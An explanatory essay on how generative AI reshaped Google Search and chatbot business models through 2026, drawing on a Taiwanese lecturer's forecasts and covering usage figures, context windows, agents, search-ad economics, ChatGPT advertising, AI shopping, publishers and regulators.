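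In 2026 Google changed the search page itself. In May it redesigned the search box for the first time in more than 25 years, according to PPC Land (2026). The new box takes pictures and files as well as words, and users can set agents to follow a subject around the clock. *Google搜尋首頁大改版 導入Gemini側邊欄與AI捷徑* (葉, 2026) reports that in November Google began replacing the "Google Search" button on its desktop home page with shortcuts for tasks such as making images and analysing documents. A sidebar now holds past Gemini conversations and a list of unfinished tasks. Robby Stein, a vice president for search products, explained that many people now come to do research in several steps, such as planning a trip, rather than to get a single answer.

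By May 2026, Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews and 900 million of the Gemini app, up from 400 million a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). It also claimed over a billion for AI Mode, and ETtoday reported in August that Gemini had passed a billion too. The AI Overviews figure is the least informative about what people want, because a summary appears whether or not the searcher asked for one, while opening Gemini is more of a choice.

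The market-research company Sensor Tower, cited by ETtoday, put ChatGPT's share of the audience for AI assistants below 50% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of over 80%. Gemini had 27.7%. Because the market is growing, ChatGPT's share could fall without it losing users, and its paying customers seem attached to it. In a survey by the subscription company Bango, reported by Techbang, 72% of ChatGPT subscribers had made it their browser's home page, a position Google spent years and a great deal of money trying to win. Subscribers are OpenAI's keenest customers, so their habits are weak evidence of what other people do.

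On this evidence, Chien was right that ChatGPT threatened the large companies and that they would respond. Their response was slow and embarrassing for about two years, then effective. The Financial Times' *Google's AI fight is moving to new ground* also judged that Google had strengthened its defences against the first wave of disruption.

### The aircraft carrier

Chien (簡) lectured on AI and future talent at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan on 3 December 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 appeared. According to a listener's summary on a blog, he compared Google's strategy to an aircraft carrier and said that an input window of more than a million tokens let Google handle more complex structures.

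The summary mentions the carrier only in connection with the context window and does not explain the image further. This goes beyond the summary, but the image would also suit a company with a search engine, a browser, a phone system and an email service, since a carrier is large, slow to turn and useful mainly for what it launches. Pichai (2026), in *Google I/O 2026*, describes a similar "full-stack" approach, from Google's own chips through its models to products used by billions. Sensor Tower attributes Gemini's growth to its close ties with Android, Google's phone system.

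The window does reflect engineering strength. In the standard design, the model compares each token with the others in the window, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. ChatGPT's early model took in about 4,000 tokens. A window of a million is 250 times as long and needs

250² = 62,500

times as many comparisons, unless engineers find shortcuts, which they have. A company that designs its own chips and runs its own data centres is well placed to pay for the rest.

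Google shared this advantage with OpenAI, which had offered programmers a model with a million-token window, GPT-4.1, since April 2025. A long window also does not replace a search index. At 1,000 tokens a page, a million tokens hold 1,000 pages, and a search system still has to choose those pages from the billions on the web.

### From chat to agents

The same lecture notes describe AI moving from chat to agents. Chien had changed his mind since 2023, when he said on the radio that ChatGPT could not reason or plan, and that its mathematical ability was sporadic and not real. He said then that a language model might cover a tenth of human abilities. Other methods might or might not achieve the rest, but he personally assumed that machines would not do so in his lifetime, which he hoped would last a good while yet.

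Chien's slides from January 2026, 27 months later, give a different picture. He lists language understanding, reading, answering questions and mathematics as the achievements of 2024, and reasoning, planning and agents as those of 2025. Better reasoning and planning, he writes, have made agents feasible. He also credits Gemini and GPT-5 with gold-medal results in the International Mathematical Olympiad and a world programming contest. (OpenAI's Olympiad result in fact came from an experimental model, not GPT-5.)

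Much of the change came from a new stage of training. Developers gave models problems with checkable answers and rewarded the attempts that reached the right answer, so the models learned to write out long reasoning before replying. Users can now often choose how much of this reasoning to pay for. When the programmer Simon Willison had one of Google's Gemini 4 models draw a pelican in 2026, the model produced 5,311 tokens at the "high" reasoning setting and 31,477 at the next setting up. The higher setting produced a better drawing and raised the cost from about 4 cents to about 24.

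An agent runs this reasoning in a loop. The model receives a goal, selects a step and calls a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system. The program adds the result to the context window, and the model selects the next step. Each step makes the text longer, so a large window helps an agent even more than it helps a chatbot.

In both his lecture and his slides, Chien uses the example of an agent running a simulated vending-machine business. The agent has to order stock, set prices and deal with customers over a long period without losing track. His slide gives Gemini 3's result as $5,000. He takes this as a shift from a software user's viewpoint to a manager's, though one simulated machine is limited evidence for that. For consumers, he expected agents to shop, look for jobs and flats, and fill in forms. ETtoday reported that by August 2026 Google said Gemini could work across more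 than 40 apps for tasks such as hailing a taxi or booking a restaurant table.

He still saw limits to AI. Another slide, headed "AI is not all-powerful" (AI並非萬能), lists weaknesses including connecting with the real world, knowledge of physical things, and the unwritten know-how inside companies. An agent that books a table is a first step toward connecting AI with the real world.

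## How search and generative AI earn money

Chien has said a good deal about what AI costs but little about who pays for it. He is not known to have compared search advertising with chatbot subscriptions in any interview or lecture. He came closest on the radio in October 2023, when he likened AI to a gold rush. He said that few of the miners struck gold, while the people who sold shovels made money early. Taiwan, he said, sells the shovels, since it manufactures the chips. Google and OpenAI are both miners in this comparison, though he did not say so.

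### What Chien said about costs

Chien's other remarks about money are mostly about spending. Besides the US$10 million for a training run, he included the cost of adapting a model to each language, which he compared with the cost of Chinese search at Google. Lin and Lu reported in March 2023 the view that languages pose no great difficulty for AI models. That view is consistent with Chien's remarks if a model learns a language cheaply from its training text and the expense is in paying people to tune and check it.

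At the March 2023 forum, Chien said that most cloud contracts run for a year and that customers usually agree on a new one in the last weeks of the old one. Large companies had cut their budgets by the end of 2022, and he thought Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft suffered most. In October he added that many companies wanted to train their own models because they feared leaking data to ChatGPT, which helped explain Nvidia's sales.

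Company budgets have since moved in the opposite direction. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion and the division's operating profit roughly tripled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's business of renting out AI computing is now about half the size of its search business.

### How a search engine sells advertising

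A search engine gives its results away and sells places beside them.

1. An advertiser picks the searches it wants to appear for, such as "running shoes", and states the most it will pay for a click.
2. When somebody makes such a search, the engine holds an automatic auction. It multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click the ad. A shop that bids $2 with a 5% chance is worth 10 cents per showing, and beats a shop that bids $3 with a 2% chance, worth 6 cents.
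3. The engine shows the winning ads above or among the ordinary links, with a label.
4. The advertiser pays only if the user clicks, and pays about as much as it needed to win. In this example that is 6 cents ÷ 5%, or $1.20. (Google's real formula also weighs the quality of the ad and the page behind it.)

Search revenue is therefore the number of ad clicks times the average price of a click. Clicks rose 8% in a year and the price rose 4%, according to figures from Alphabet's quarterly filing reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue, to $63.35 billion for the quarter (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12).

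Google pays part of its advertising income to browser makers, phone makers and partner sites that send it users or carry its ads. These payments came to $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 20% of its $82.0 billion in advertising revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026).

### Five cents a user, five cents a search

Chien also said on the radio that 200 million people had used ChatGPT. He did not divide his two figures, but the result is striking:

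$10 million ÷ 200 million users = 5 cents per user.

Chien's training figure was low for the best models of the time. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which would be 50 cents or more per user. But a company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its users, while it pays for every answer. If an answer costs one cent, five questions cost as much as one user's share of the training at Chien's figure. If 200 million people ask ten questions a week, the answers cost about $1 billion a year, a hundred times his figure for training.

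The one-cent figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for 2023. In December 2022, Altman put the cost of a ChatGPT conversation at a few cents. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, estimated that a search handled by a language model cost about ten times as much as an ordinary one, according to the Taiwanese blog post *比一般搜尋貴 10 倍!微軟 Bing 與 Google Bard AI 是場極致的燒錢大戰*. Better chips and software have since made each token much cheaper, but reasoning models generate many more of them. For example, Willison's most elaborate pelican drawing from Gemini 4 cost 24 cents.

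On the income side, Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. Four quarters like the latest one would bring in $253 billion, so

$253 billion ÷ 5 trillion searches ≈ 5 cents per search.

This figure is an upper limit, because the number of searches has grown since Google gave it and the revenue includes ads in Gmail, Maps and the Play store. Dividing Alphabet's $198 billion of this revenue for 2024 by the number of searches at about the same time gives 4 cents per search. Google can thus afford to spend a cent on an answer, but not 25 cents, unless advertisers will pay a lot to appear beside the question.

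### How chatbots earn money

OpenAI started with subscriptions. In mid-2025 it projected that they would bring in $10 billion that year, $20 billion in 2026 and about $35 billion in 2027, according to Sun (2025). It also sells workplace plans and charges programmers by the token to use its models in their own products.

Google gains when people search more, provided that some of the searches are commercial. A company that charges a flat subscription fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber asks more questions, but its costs rise. If each answer costs one cent, an $8 monthly plan covers 800 answers, but at 24 cents it covers 33. Charging by the token avoids this problem. Usage limits do too, but they annoy customers.

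Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so OpenAI turned to advertising to cover the cost of serving them. Altman had called ads a last resort in 2024. In January 2026 the company announced tests in the United States on the free version and the $8 Go plan, with no ads on more expensive plans, as Willison noted from the announcement. The ads would appear at the bottom of answers, according to Oreskovic (2026). Sarah Friar, the finance chief, defended the decision at Davos by saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

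OpenAI soon moved towards Google's methods. It had already hired Shivakumar Venkataraman, who used to run Google's search ads, and in 2026 it began charging by the click. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that the pilot was earning at a rate of $100 million a year within two months, and that OpenAI projected $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. Google's search business takes in $2.5 billion in less than four days. By October, OpenAI had 60,000 advertisers and was cutting prices, according to DIGITIMES (2026).

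Ads may also make people trust a chatbot less. Search engines label paid links in a list of results, but a paid recommendation inside a paragraph would be hard to spot. Parmy Olson wrote in the Taipei Times (2026) that OpenAI says it does not mix ads into its answers, and that Anthropic denies planning any ads in its assistant, Claude. Olson also wrote that companies can try to influence answers without buying ads. A maker of climbing shoes, for example, can try to get people talking about its shoes in articles, reviews and Reddit threads, hoping that chatbots will repeat the praise. Users see no label warning them of this. According to *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026), how far ads can cover a chatbot's costs before they put people off is still an open research question.

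### Buchheit's argument

In December 2022, Buchheit argued on Twitter that AI would end search engines by answering questions directly, which removes the need for the results page, where Google earns most of its income. Even if Google caught up in AI, he argued, it could not deploy it fully without destroying its best business.

Google's AI Overviews appeared on 15% of results pages in mid-2025 and 43% a year later, according to Similarweb figures in ETtoday's *Google搜尋AI摘要覆蓋率達43% 網站流量面臨新挑戰* (2026). Visits to Google's AI Mode rose from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026.

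AI summaries seem to reduce clicks. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary link on 8% of results pages with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. But Pew compared different searches, and Google tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, where people would click less anyway. The true effect is probably smaller than the near-halving that headlines reported.

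Google's income still grew. Search brought in $39.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT launched, and 60% more four years later. Growth also sped up as the summaries spread, from 10% in the first quarter of 2025 to the 19% that Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* reports for the first quarter of 2026.

One reason is that Google earns nothing from the clicks Pew counted. If a summary saves somebody a visit to Wikipedia, Wikipedia loses a reader, but Google's revenue is unaffected. In *AI x Commerce*, Moore and Rampell (2025) note that Google earns nothing when somebody searches for the number of protons in a caesium atom, but a lot when somebody searches for the best tennis racket. They argue that Google could lose 95% of its searches and increase its revenue if it kept the commercial ones. They are venture capitalists and the 95%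 is an illustration, but the basic point is sound. Google has also put ads into AI Overviews, although it had none in the Gemini app as of January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Buchheit's argument has looked stronger since October 2026. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that search revenue growth had slowed for a second straight quarter, and that Google gave AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason. Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, yet ad clicks were growing more slowly than earlier in the year. Сизов (2026) explains in *Здобутки штучного інтелекту Google справили песимістичне враження на експертів* that AI Mode carries fewer ads than the main results page, and that a good answer leaves people less reason to click on an ad. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day, a loss of more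 than $500 billion.

A 12% rise is still far from destruction. What happens next depends on whether AI Mode replaces ordinary searches or adds to them. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary search earns 5 cents and an AI Mode question earns 2 cents. A hundred ordinary searches earn $5.00. If 20 of them move to AI Mode, the total falls to $4.40. If people instead ask 20 extra questions there, it rises to $5.40. Google favours the second account, and told the Financial Times that people make 10% more of the kinds of searches that produce summaries. It does not publish what an AI Mode question earns, so outsiders cannot calculate the net effect. In his column *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, the search marketer Duane Forrester (2026) sums up the quarter as AI Mode "growing faster than it earns" and considers all but one of Google's explanations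 temporary.

Buchheit wrote of deploying AI "fully", and Google has avoided that test by keeping the old results page alongside the new one.

### Shopping by conversation

If commercial searches fund the rest, Google has the most to lose in shopping. Chien predicted on the radio in 2023 that shoppers would talk to online stores, and gave momo and PChome, two large Taiwanese stores, as examples. His host suggested asking a store for a birthday present for her mother, and he agreed.

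By January 2026, Chien's (簡) slides called AI shopping "a New Game Changer" and now placed it inside an answer engine, with examples from Gemini, ChatGPT (whose Instant Checkout worked with Walmart) and Perplexity. The assistant recommends and compares products, then pays on the customer's behalf. Chien does not discuss what this change means for stores. A store that runs its own assistant keeps its customer, but one that sells through ChatGPT depends on another company to recommend it, much as it already depends on Google, and may also owe a commission on each sale.

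The slides cite a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 71% of consumers wanted generative AI in their shopping, though people who say this in a survey may not go on to buy anything that way. The podcasters Ryan and Scharmüller say in *Sam Altman SCREWS UP ChatGPT Shopping* that OpenAI later abandoned its shopping feature. Their company sells services to Google advertisers, so it has reason to welcome the news. Google introduced "Business Agents" for individual brands (Tucker, 2026). These are closer to Chien's 2023 idea, except that customers reach the brand through Google.

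### Publishers and regulators

Websites have long let Google copy their pages because it sent them visitors, who could see ads or buy subscriptions. An AI summary also uses those pages, but people who read it may not visit the sites. Similarweb found that the number of AI answers citing sources rose more than fivefold in a year, while visits to the cited sites did not keep pace.

Publishers use "Google zero" to mean the point at which search sends them no visitors. It is hard to say how much of the search traffic they have lost so far is due to AI. HuffPost's search traffic fell by more than half in three years, according to the newsletter writer unclestocknotes in *Google 不再只是搜尋引擎*, but AI Overviews only reached American users in May 2024. Reuters' *Google zero will cement media winners and losers* (2025) reports that changes to Google's ranking had already reduced the search visibility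 of British newspapers such as the Guardian and the Daily Mail by up to 40% in 2022.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI breaks competition law, according to iThome's *AI Overviews* (2026). Britain's competition authority proposed in January 2026 letting publishers refuse AI Overviews, and in June Britain required Google to offer a separate opt-out. Until then, publishers could keep their text out of the summaries only by giving up the preview text under their ordinary links or leaving search altogether.

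The British remedy may help less than publishers hope. A newspaper that withdraws alone gets no visitors back if Google can summarise a rival's report of the same event. It would gain bargaining power only if many publishers withdrew together, or if it had stories nobody else could report.

The European Union has also acted against Google's advantage over other AI companies. OpenAI asked in 2024 to use Google's search results in ChatGPT because it found Microsoft's Bing inadequate, and Google refused, according to 钛媒体's *Google 被迫开门，ChatGPT 将拿到搜索数据和安卓权限*. On 16 July 2026 the EU ordered Google to open search data and parts of Android to competitors, including ChatGPT. Google is separately appealing two fines under the same law, the Digital Markets Act. Alphabet has set aside $1.0 billion for the fines, which is about a day and a half of Google's search ad revenue at the present rate.
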